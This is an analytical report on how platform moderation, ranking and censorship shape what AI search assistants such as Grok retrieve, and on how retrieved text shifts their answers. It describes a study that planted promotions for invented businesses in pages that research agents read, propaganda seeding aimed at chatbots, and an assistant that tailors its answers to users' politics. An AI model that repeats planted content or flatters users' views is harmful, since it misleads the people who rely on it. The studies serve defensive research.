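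## Whether a platform's moderation and ranking reach the assistant

Moderators can shape an assistant's answers only if the assistant reads different posts when a platform changes its rules or ranking. Grok is a good test case because it relies heavily on X. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, Grok cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia, its next most common source, 12,507 times. X has also published much of the code behind its home feed, so outsiders can examine some of what happens to a post before Grok might read it.

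### Tracing the feed back to its inputs

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the code that X released in September 2025. They started from the finished "For You" feed and worked backwards through the code, because it runs to about 615,000 lines and X left out many of the settings that determine what users see.

They used X's public statements to choose which components to inspect. For each one, they checked that the feed in the release actually calls it, then followed its inputs upstream until the trail ended, either inside the published code or at something X had withheld. They gave each component one of four grades:

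| Grade | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The feed drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers X uses in practice | How far the feed marks down posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | That a decision happens and what comes out of it | Grok's labels on posts |
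| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

They avoided false alarms by checking whether the feed calls a component. The release still contains code from 2023 that refers to 36 settings defined nowhere in the current version. These settings look like secrets, but the 2025 feed no longer uses that code.

One example is a reply by an author who pays for a blue checkmark, scored for a viewer who doesn't follow that author. About 35 sources can supply posts from outside the viewer's network, and unpublished settings determine which sources run. If the reply is less than 48 hours old, a model called Navi predicts the chances of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a repost. The feed adds up these predictions using weights that X has not published. It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post is a reply and by 0.75 again because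 the viewer doesn't follow the author, which leaves 56% of the original score. X may use different multipliers in practice.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the feed's code depends on something missing from the release. Ten are grade III or IV, including both ranking models, the prompts behind Grok's labels and the definitions of those labels. The researchers conclude that the components that filter and rank posts are the least inspectable. This is true of the models but a little too broad for the rest, because X could make the 30 ranking weights, which are grade II, fully inspectable by publishing a list of numbers.

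In March 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts are gone from the 2025 feed, but Navi still receives the author's checkmark status. Without the missing numbers, outsiders can't tell how much that status counts, or whether paying for a checkmark still increases an author's reach.

The audit also can't show what X runs today. Bekavac and Mayer counted only two substantive updates to this code since its first release in March 2023, although Musk said then that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours.

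### Grok's labels on posts

In the 2025 code, a layer attaches 13 annotations from Grok to each post. Four mark gore, adult content, spam and violence. Others rate a post as low quality or as "slop", sort it by topic, or record its political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. The release does not define these terms. Grok annotates each post once and X stores the results, so a mistaken spam label could still be attached whenever the feed considers the post.

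A model from the assistant's own maker can therefore help sort posts that the assistant may later read. In the released code, the annotations can feed four filters, the ranking model and one adjustment to the final score, but the whole layer and each filter are off by default. X has announced that it uses Grok in its recommendations, though the release does not show which of these settings are on.

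The political label is the most sensitive and has the least visible effect. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, ranking input or score adjustment that uses it. The system can log how many left, right and neutral posts it showed each user, though that logging is also off by default. The audit provides no evidence that Grok ranks posts lower because of their politics, but it can't rule this out because unpublished software could use the same label.

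Grok's labels could create a loop that affects which posts it later finds. If Grok wrongly labels a post as spam and the feed drops it, fewer people see the post and it gets fewer likes. X's Top search then ranks the post lower, so Grok is less likely to find it when searching. The audit supports the first step, provided the spam filter is on, and X's description of its search formula supports the step from likes to ranking, but the loop as a whole is still an inference.

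X published a rewritten version of the feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land. Bekavac and Mayer did not audit this version. In its notes on the new code, X (2026) describes the ranker as a "Grok-based transformer", which could be misleading. X adapted the design of Grok-1, an early open model, to predict likes, replies, blocks and reports from each user's history, not to judge whether a post is true or agreeable. Grox, a component X added to the release in May, is closer to moderation because its tasks include spam detection and policy enforcement.

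### Search is not the feed

The audit covers the home feed, but Grok finds posts by searching X or by reading the thread where a user has tagged it. A post can be available in one place and not the other. The 2025 feed drops everything older than 48 hours, whereas X's search index also holds older posts. According to X's *About search rules and restrictions*, X may remove accounts from search for repetitive or automated posting, while their followers still receive their posts.

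X's help pages and SpaceXSI's guide to Grok's search tool allow a rough comparison:

| What happens to a post | Home feed | Search for people | Grok's search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or the author deletes it | Unavailable | Unavailable | An attempt to fetch it fails |
| X limits its reach | X can exclude it | X can exclude it | Not documented |
| X ranks it by predicted or past engagement | Yes | In Top, not in Latest | Offers Top and Latest, but the ranker is not documented |
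| X filters its author for spam-like behaviour | Followers still receive it | X can exclude it | Not documented |
| X filters it by Grok's labels | Code exists but is off by default | Not documented | Not documented |

Of X's moderation measures, deletion is the most likely to affect what Grok retrieves. Reach limits probably affect it too, since they can include exclusion from search and it would be odd for X to build Grok a separate index without those limits. They can also apply to whole accounts. In 2023, Fortune reported that X had begun restricting accounts it judged likely to contain sensitive media, and that the restrictions could include exclusion from search.

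It is less clear whether Latest search leaves out posts whose reach X has limited, because the short list of what X filters out there ends with "and so on". If Latest includes these posts, Grok could find them there even though X has tried to keep them out of view.

X's search runs on an index called Earlybird. Bekavac and Mayer's audit lists a filter in Earlybird's code that can screen out authors with a low reputation score. X calculates that score from who follows whom, and gives accounts flagged as verified the highest starting weight. Search results could therefore depend on the author as well as the post. As with the feed, the filter's presence in the code does not show that X uses it.

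Top search might also work differently for Grok than for a person. For people, X selects candidate posts partly by the searcher's location and interests, and scores them partly by whether the author is in the searcher's network. A program that calls Grok may have no location, interests or network on X. Its Top results could then depend more on general popularity, though this is a guess about an undocumented system.

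Outsiders could test with little effort whether at least X's reach limits apply to Grok's search. X puts a visible label on posts whose reach it has limited for breaking its rules. A tester could collect labelled posts, restrict Grok's search to each author's account and the day of the post, and ask Grok to list and cite everything the account wrote that day. If Grok regularly cited unlabelled posts from the same accounts but never the labelled ones, the limits would appear to apply to its search.

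Thread fetches could spoil this test because they ignore the account and date filters. But the response lists each function that Grok called, so the tester can discard any run that included a thread fetch. SpaceXSI charges $5 per 1,000 posts, so fetching 5,000 posts would cost $25 plus the model's usual fees.

### What users bring from the feed

The home feed can also influence which threads people bring Grok into, even when Grok runs no search. Most requests to Grok on X come from people replying in an existing thread, and many of them presumably found the thread in their feed.

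Labels usually arrive too late on this route. X displays Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers, once enough other contributors rate them helpful. Wack and Warren checked 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Only 968 (3.3%) displayed a note when the researchers collected the data, and 55 of those had displayed one before the first request to Grok. Grok typically answered within a minute. Bobek and colleagues, who included all kinds of requests, not only fact-checks, found that 4.9% of 69,157 posts had received a note, whether or not it was displayed.

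Even a note that appears in time may not get into Grok's context. Notes therefore have almost no chance of changing Grok's first answer about a post. They could matter more in later searches, when Grok might find an old post with a note attached.

### Hate speech on X after the change of owner

If moderation affects assistants, a large change in a platform's rules should first show up in its posts. The best-known recent case is Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, after which the company cut most of its staff, including many who worked on safety. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, tracked English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. They searched for slurs and similar terms, then used software to filter out posts that were not toxic. Of 100 remaining posts that they read, 91 were clearly harmful.

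The weekly number of hate posts was about 50% higher after the purchase, while posts in general rose by 8%. These figures imply that the share of hate posts rose by about 39% (1.50 / 1.08 = 1.39). The share matters more than the number here because an assistant reads only a sample of posts. Likes on hate posts rose by 70%, compared with 4% for ordinary posts, which also matters because Top search favors posts with more likes.

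This evidence covers only the platform, because xAI did not release Grok until November 2023. It is also weak evidence about any particular rule, because the rise began just before the purchase and Hickey and colleagues say they can't attribute it to a policy. Hate speech as they narrowly define it is rare. Their hate sample contained about 3,000 posts, while their sample of ordinary posts contained 17 million. At the rates seen before or after the purchase, Grok would hardly ever base an answer about car deliveries on such a post, though it would be more likely to do so when asked about immigrants or Jews.

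X's approach since the purchase makes the question about search more important. Its slogan is "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning that it leaves more hateful posts up but shows them to fewer people. The invented refugee-centre example shows what this could do to an assistant that reads 20 of 1,000 posts, 60 of them hostile:

- If moderators delete half the hostile posts, the assistant can expect to read 0.6 of them.
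- If the platform leaves all 60 up but halves their chance of selection, the expected number is also 0.6.
- If the platform leaves all 60 up and the assistant's search ignores the limit, the number is 1.2.

In this example, switching from deleting hostile posts to limiting their reach would make little difference to people. But it would double the hostile posts the assistant reads if its search doesn't apply those limits.

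Other platforms could have a similar gap. In two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, filtering offensive content changed its visibility but not users' behaviour (*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, 2026). If people keep writing the same things, the filter helps an assistant only when the assistant's own search applies it.

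### Experiments on X's ranking

Randomised experiments give better evidence on ranking than before-and-after comparisons. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Some installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed.

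| Posts in the feed | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The loss of news is far larger than the political tilt, which gets most of the attention. If Top search had the same effect, an assistant asked about a breaking story would retrieve fewer reports by news organisations and more posts by activists. That could change the facts in its answer and which sources it treats as authorities.

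These numbers don't transfer directly to search, however. The chronological feed contains only posts from accounts a person follows, and many people follow news outlets. The algorithm adds posts from strangers, which lowers the share of news even if it doesn't penalize news itself. Search doesn't start from a list of followed accounts. A fair test for Grok would compare Top and Latest results for the same query. X has also replaced its ranking system since 2023.

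In the experiment, users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through the algorithm. An assistant that starts each search afresh wouldn't keep a list of followed accounts, so its answers might recover faster than people's opinions if the ranking changed back. But the activists' new followers could keep liking their posts, and those likes would still count in Top search.

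*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that also compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological timeline. After reading posts the ranking had picked, users tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. This experiment also concerned the feed and its human readers, but it suggests that engagement, which has the largest weight in X's formula for Top search, is not a neutral measure of which posts are worth reading.

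### Meta's changes in 2025

Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads on 7 January 2025. Schneider (2025) records in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that the new rules allow users to allege mental illness or abnormality based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta also scaled back what it calls proactive enforcement.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. It analysed nearly eight million comments, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts:

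| Type of comment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000+ |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

These are large increases, and the group blames Meta's policy. But the change came in the same month a new president took office, and Facebook users may have been angrier at politicians regardless of the rules. A comparison with a platform that kept its rules would help to separate the two explanations. Threats were still rare, as the two counts together make up about 0.12% of the comments.

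Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the prevalence of violating content as consistent across most problem areas at the end of 2025. This does not refute the campaign group, because Meta was comparing one quarter with the quarter before, when the new rules already applied, and comments that the rules now allow no longer count as violations. A platform can therefore relax its rules, carry more hostile text and still report stable prevalence. A developer who judged a source by that figure could miss the change in what their assistant might retrieve.

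This evidence shows only that an assistant with access to Facebook comments would have had more of them to find, not that any assistant read the additional comments.

### State-moderated platforms

Government censorship should provide a stronger test than a change in a company's rules, because a state can order every platform in a country to remove posts about a subject. An assistant that searched only those platforms could give a one-sided answer without being instructed to.

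A platform's influence on an assistant is hard to isolate when a developer under the same government may also train its model to avoid the subjects the platform censors. *R1dacted* (2025) examined censorship by the model itself in R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found a strong pattern of it. The researchers then gave all 10,030 of their censorship prompts to QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, which is also in China. QwQ clearly refused only 13, most of them about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 4 June 1989.

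Two models from the same country can therefore behave very differently, which suggests that the difference comes from their developers' choices. But counting clear refusals can miss some censorship, because a model can answer and still leave out what a censor would have removed. The test also covered only the models' own answers, so it doesn't show what further effect censored search results would have.

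A tester could put the same questions to R1 and QwQ in three conditions: without search, with search limited to Chinese platforms, and with open-web search. If R1 refused in all three, its training or instructions would be the likely cause, and its refusals would hide any effect of the sources. QwQ is more useful here because it usually answers. If it described the events of 1989 accurately without search but left out the killings when it read only Chinese platforms, the difference would come from retrieval. The tester would still need to compare the saved pages with open-web pages in the same language, since searching in Chinese could change the answer even without censorship.

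## How far answers move when the retrieved text changes

An assistant can read different posts after a platform changes its rules and still give the same answer. How much the answer changes seems to depend partly on whether the user wants a recommendation, a fact or a judgement about values. Researchers have measured the effect best for recommendations. For facts, most of the evidence comes from audits that count false answers without controlling what the assistant read. For values, there are only a few experiments. Most of them are about political leaning, and none used posts from a live platform.

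### Recommendations

In the Cornell experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how often one altered page changes a research agent's report. In the main test, they gave the three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a broadband contract, finding brunch or picking antivirus software. These included several rewordings of the same question.

The researchers put their own software between the agent and the search service. When a search returned the chosen page, the software added a short promotion for an invented business to the text before passing it to the agent. If no search returned that page, the agent received only unaltered results. The researchers did not change the live web, so no real user could come across the promotion.

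The invented name never appeared in runs where the altered text had not reached the agent. In the table, which gives the results of altering a single page, the last column is therefore the product of the two before it:

| Test | Exposure | Named the invention once exposed | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, main topics | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM, main topics | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
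| OmniThink, main topics | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM, supplements | 21.5% | 46.5% | 10.0% |

STORM's reports named the business more often than Co-STORM's. STORM retrieves more than twice as many pages per question, which gives it more chances to find the altered page. Once it had retrieved the promotion, STORM was slightly less likely than Co-STORM to repeat it.

Exposure also explains nearly all of the gap between the supplement test and the main test. The promotion for a made-up compound reached Co-STORM in only 99 of 460 runs, but 46 of those 99 reports named the compound, which is close to Co-STORM's average rate for invented businesses. The 10% rate across all runs is therefore not evidence that the model was more careful about health.

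In another version of the test, the agents read whole Reddit threads. The promotion then made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of the text they retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of the exposed reports named the business. The refugee-centre example did not show whether a single post can change an answer or whether the assistant follows the majority. For recommendations, one comment was often enough. But the business was invented, so there were no bad reviews to contradict the comment. A promotion for a real product with poor reviews would probably have less effect.

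The topic mattered too. Once exposed, Co-STORM mentioned the invention in 89% of reports about brunch but in only 14% of product comparisons. A question about which of two vacuum cleaners is better gives little reason to mention a third, which may explain the gap. These rates come from few reports, however. Topics averaged 16 questions, and 89% probably means eight reports out of nine.

Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received that page, but named the business only about half the time. Citation counts would therefore have overstated the page's effect on Co-STORM's recommendations.

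An altered report typically contained one bad recommendation, and the rest of it usually changed little. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, altered reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 against the clean report on the same question. Clean reports on different questions from the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. A fairer comparison would use two clean reports on the same question, because an agent's reports vary from run to run anyway.

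### False claims and propaganda

Researchers usually study factual answers by testing finished products on false claims that are already circulating. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The questions covered 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or people aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. Each narrative had one neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

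An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots debunked false claims about three-quarters of the time. They also left false claims entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results left claims unchallenged more often than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claim in most cases.

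Google objected that such questions are rare and unlike normal use. This is a fair point about how often people see these errors, but the answers are no better for those who do ask.

NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a claim than in answers that succeeded. This is one sign that sources affect answers, but it is only a correlation. If a claim is obscure, Claude may find poor sources and also have little other information to correct it with.

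NewsGuard's own audits go back further, and at first sight they show a sharp decline. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. But the chatbots had also stopped refusing to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* gives the refusal rates, and the last row below is what remains:

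| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |

The share of good answers therefore rose as well. Among the questions that the chatbots answered, the error rate rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. This suggests that the end of refusals accounts for about half of the apparent rise, but the estimate is rough because the questions that chatbots used to refuse may have been the hardest.

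The other half could come from new models, harder claims, or web access, which many of the chatbots gained during the same year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Individual products moved in different directions. Perplexity went from debunking every claim to repeating almost half of them, according to The Decoder, while France's Mistral stayed at 37%, according to Euronews (2025). In January 2026, the average for 11 chatbots was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each audit uses only about ten claims from recent news, so a difference of a few points between audits means little.

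An assistant can also cite a propaganda outlet without repeating propaganda. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga asked four assistants 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 parliamentary election. They collected 18,263 answers over ten weeks. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. But the factual answers that the researchers could check were mostly accurate.

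The assistants differed widely on the same questions. Gemini cited such sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers and OpenAI's search service in 16.8%, so the supply of Russian-language pages is only part of the explanation. In a similar study of Sweden's election, the figure was 20.9% for answers in Russian, 0.1% in Swedish and under 1% in Arabic and Somali, so the problem seems specific to Russian rather than common to all minority languages.

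Some of these results concern values more than facts. Claude described Latvia's electoral system using material from Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian authorities publish the same information. It got the facts right but treated a foreign government agency as an authority on Latvian elections. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used state media explained what those outlets were.

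When asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, the assistants cited hostile sources in as many as 80% of answers. Checking these answers for accuracy is of limited use because people disagree about the correct answer. Finding out whether the sources changed the assistants' position would require asking the same question with those sources removed.

ChatGPT and DeepSeek responded differently to a false claim about a petition in Taiwan for the president's resignation. Asked in English how many people had signed, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. According to NewsGuard, when DeepSeek was asked a similar question in Mandarin, it cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and repeated the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Because both the model and the language differed, the difference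 in answers can't be attributed to the sources alone.

The language of a question can also affect the answer through training. NPR mentions a study in *Nature* that found models were more positive about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese-language media.

### Deliberate seeding or a lack of good sources

There are two explanations for why assistants repeat state propaganda. One is deliberate seeding, often called "LLM grooming", in which someone floods the web with false stories so that language models will retrieve them or train on them. The other is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so an assistant uses whatever it finds.

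The dispute centres on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A month later NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

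Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They objected that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test with 13 English prompts. They put each to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

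Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), nearly all of them from Copilot. Only four of those answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

All 34 references to Pravda sites came from answers to ten narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the references better than grooming does. If grooming had worked broadly, they argue, the sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts.

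This is good evidence about when users are at risk, but weaker evidence against seeding. Someone who wants to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that nobody else has written about, so a successful seeding campaign would leave much the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Lawfare describes seeding and data voids working together, with a story spreading through fringe outlets until it dominates the little an assistant can find on the subject.

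The Latvian study suggests that covert networks matter less than outlets that operate openly. The Pravda network made up 1% of references to hostile sources, far behind Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and Russian state foundations. The most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Counting references can understate the network's influence, though, because other sites may repeat its stories.

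AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce, according to a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which NPR cites. If that is right, a platform that removes false posts helps an assistant most when the assistant can still find accurate sources. If a subject has no reliable coverage, removing some false posts may only lead the assistant to the rest.

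### The political leaning of retrieved text

To test values, a researcher has to keep the model fixed, change the leaning of what it reads and see whether its position changes. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* sets out a way to measure this for politics and gender. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from retrieved documents. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) separates the language model from the embedder, the software that picks out relevant documents, and defines three averages over a set of questions:

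- Embedder bias is the leaning of the top document retrieved.
- Model bias is the leaning of the model's answers when it has no document.
- RAG bias is the leaning of its answers when it has one.

The paper connects the three with a linear model. In simplified form, such a model looks like this:

bias of the answers = a + s × bias of the retrieved text

Here a is the leaning of the answers when the retrieved text is neutral, and s is how far the answers move for each unit of bias in the text. When s is 0, the text's bias has no effect on the model's answers, and when s is 1, the answers shift by the full amount of that bias.

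*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a relation of this kind on four language models that read two, three or five documents, giving each position in the list its own weight. For political bias, a linear formula accurately predicted the leaning of answers that had not been used to fit it. R², the share of the variation it explained, ranged from 0.899 to 0.987.

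These high R² values show that the effect is regular, not that it is large. A model whose answers barely moved would also score close to 1 if they moved in perfect proportion to the text. The size of the effect depends on s.

Under the formula, answers can also look balanced because two biases cancel out. In an invented example, suppose a model leans left by 0.2 when it reads neutral text, s is 0.5, and the posts it retrieves lean right by 0.4. Its answers will be neutral. If the platform changes its ranking and the posts become neutral, the answers will lean left by 0.2, even though the posts are now more balanced and the developer has changed nothing. A developer who tested only the finished answers would have no warning of such a change.

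In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested larger models. They asked six of them 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion, then gave them up to 80,000 words of political writing and asked again. Half of the 14 reading topics leaned conservative and half progressive. In a second version, the models researched the same topics on the web. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each possible action implied a political position. The table shows how often the models' positions changed.

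| Model | Stated position, after reading | Stated position, after web research | Action, after reading | Action, after web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

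Web research is closer than long reading to what a search assistant does, and it changed stated positions less in every model. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the research agent works from short excerpts and summaries. But actions changed almost as often after research as after reading, so a test that only asks an assistant for its opinion could miss part of the effect.

The table overstates the models' net movement in either direction, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-5's stated positions moved a net 7.2 percentage points towards conservatism after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressivism after progressive ones. Geng and colleagues think conservative texts had more effect overall because most models started out progressive and so had more room to move right. Grok 4 doesn't fit this explanation well. It also gave more progressive than conservative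 answers at the start, but it moved 2.2 points after conservative texts and 15.2 after progressive ones.

Some of the changes may also be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Repeating the question without giving the model anything to read in between would show how many of them are.

To find out which part of the text caused the shifts, the researchers also blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. The shifts in Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not consistently shrink. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than what it says about the specific issue. If they are right, a moderator who removed every post about abortion might not stop an otherwise partisan set of posts from affecting an assistant's position on abortion. But each result seems to rest on about 30 answers, and 200 sentences are a small part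 of an 80,000-word text.

Deliberate argument had a much larger effect than reading. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after debating another model, and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed about a quarter of its positions in both cases. A thread on X in which several users argue with Grok may be more like these debates than like reading a book, though the subjects were different and the persuaders were other language models.

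Books and long documents are also a poor substitute for posts. A search on X might return forty short posts by people who disagree, many of them jokes or insults. The experiments on refusals tested values more directly, but they did not focus on live posts either. A better test would be to give the same model saved posts on one subject, vary only the share that are hostile, and record which side its answers favor.

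### One answer and lasting drift

All of these experiments measure an assistant's response soon after it reads something. Geng and colleagues did not test how long the shifts last. In an ordinary search assistant, the shifts should end with the conversation. They could last longer if the assistant keeps notes between conversations, or if its developer later trains a model on the same posts.

An assistant's answers can also drift even if it has no memory of earlier searches. If a platform's posts become more hostile and stay that way, each new search will find similarly hostile posts. Detecting this drift requires repeating the same questions over months.

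Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, offer a statistical test for such changes. It works in four steps:

1. Ask a set of questions several times each in two periods.
2. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists for each period.
3. Measure how similar the two averages are.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the periods many times, and count how often the shuffled averages are at least as far apart as the real ones.

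If that happens less than 5% of the time, the test reports a change. To evaluate it, Kröger and Barkett changed models' system prompts, for instance by telling one it was a believing Christian. Across all their experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and wrongly reported a change in five of 196 unchanged pairs. It also detected all 37 changes in a set based on Grok 4's real system prompt.

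The method assumes that the model stays the same, and it doesn't identify the cause of a change. Applied to an assistant that reads live posts, it would raise an alarm whenever the news changed. Repeating the test also adds false alarms. With a 5% error rate and one test a month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), if the tests are independent. Kröger and Barkett note that continuous monitoring would need a correction for this.

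Model updates are the most serious difficulty, because someone tracking a product's answers through an update could easily blame the posts it was reading for a change the update caused. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer adapted its answers on abortion to liberal users but still did so for conservative ones. Its average position hardly changed, so a simple bias score would not have shown this. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), an update seems to have moved OpenAI's main model towards political neutrality.

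Developers can also change retrieval during a study. Shortly before Latvia's election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, according to Propastop. The researchers think its search or filtering system may have changed. Both outlets may have kept publishing as before.

Publishing an audit can make its questions less useful for later audits. After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said that some of its answers had also changed. Fact-checks of the tested claims can also end up in later training data, and Wack and other researchers found that this may greatly improve models' answers to the same questions. Repeating old questions could therefore show progress that doesn't extend to new falsehoods. Using new questions each time, as NewsGuard does, avoids this problem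 but makes the results harder to compare.

A tester could separate most of these causes with a frozen corpus, a saved copy of the retrieved pages. Suppose an assistant takes one side of a dispute in 20% of runs in March and 32% in June. The tester then gives the June version the pages saved in March, and it takes that side in 29% of runs. Changes to the model or its instructions then account for about 9 of the 12 percentage points, and the new pages for about 3. If the developer still offers the March version, the tester should also give it the June pages, because an update can change how sensitive a model is to retrieved text.

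## Whether filtering sources removes the problem, and who judges quality

A developer that can neutralise bad sources doesn't need a platform to remove them, and so regains control over the assistant. Researchers have tested filters and other remedies against planted recommendations and against the drop in refusals that retrieval can cause, but a remedy for one problem often has no effect on the other.

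### Dropping user posts

The bluntest filter excludes all user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM by removing eight sites from the agent's search results: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. The agent then answered the same 176 questions.

| Average per report | All sources | Without the eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
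| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The filter stops any promotion planted on those eight sites, because the text never reaches the model, but it does not stop promotions on a small unlisted forum or on an ordinary website that someone has hacked.

Co-STORM ran no extra searches to replace the missing pages, so it wrote its reports from less material. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filter makes reports worse, but a fall of 0.04 on a five-point scale is tiny. They argue that their measures miss much of the loss, because the quality score mainly reflects how well the language model writes and the diversity measure doesn't fully capture the difference between a customer's story and a company's help page. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how the loss affects readers. A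 better test would be to have people try to cancel a contract using one version of the report or the other, and count how many succeed.

### Why user posts are hard to replace

For some questions, user posts are the best evidence available. A broadband company's website gives the official way to cancel, but it is unlikely to include the fact that staff will make three counter-offers first, or that bills may keep arriving afterwards. Customers who have cancelled can explain both. A clinical trial can estimate how many patients get a side effect, but patients know more about how to get through a working day with it.

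In the Cornell data, STORM retrieved 163 user-generated pages for more than one question on the same topic, and 84 of them were about cancelling a Comcast or Amazon service. Dropping user posts would therefore remove a lot of evidence about cancellation, but if they are kept, a single planted comment could be retrieved for many different questions.

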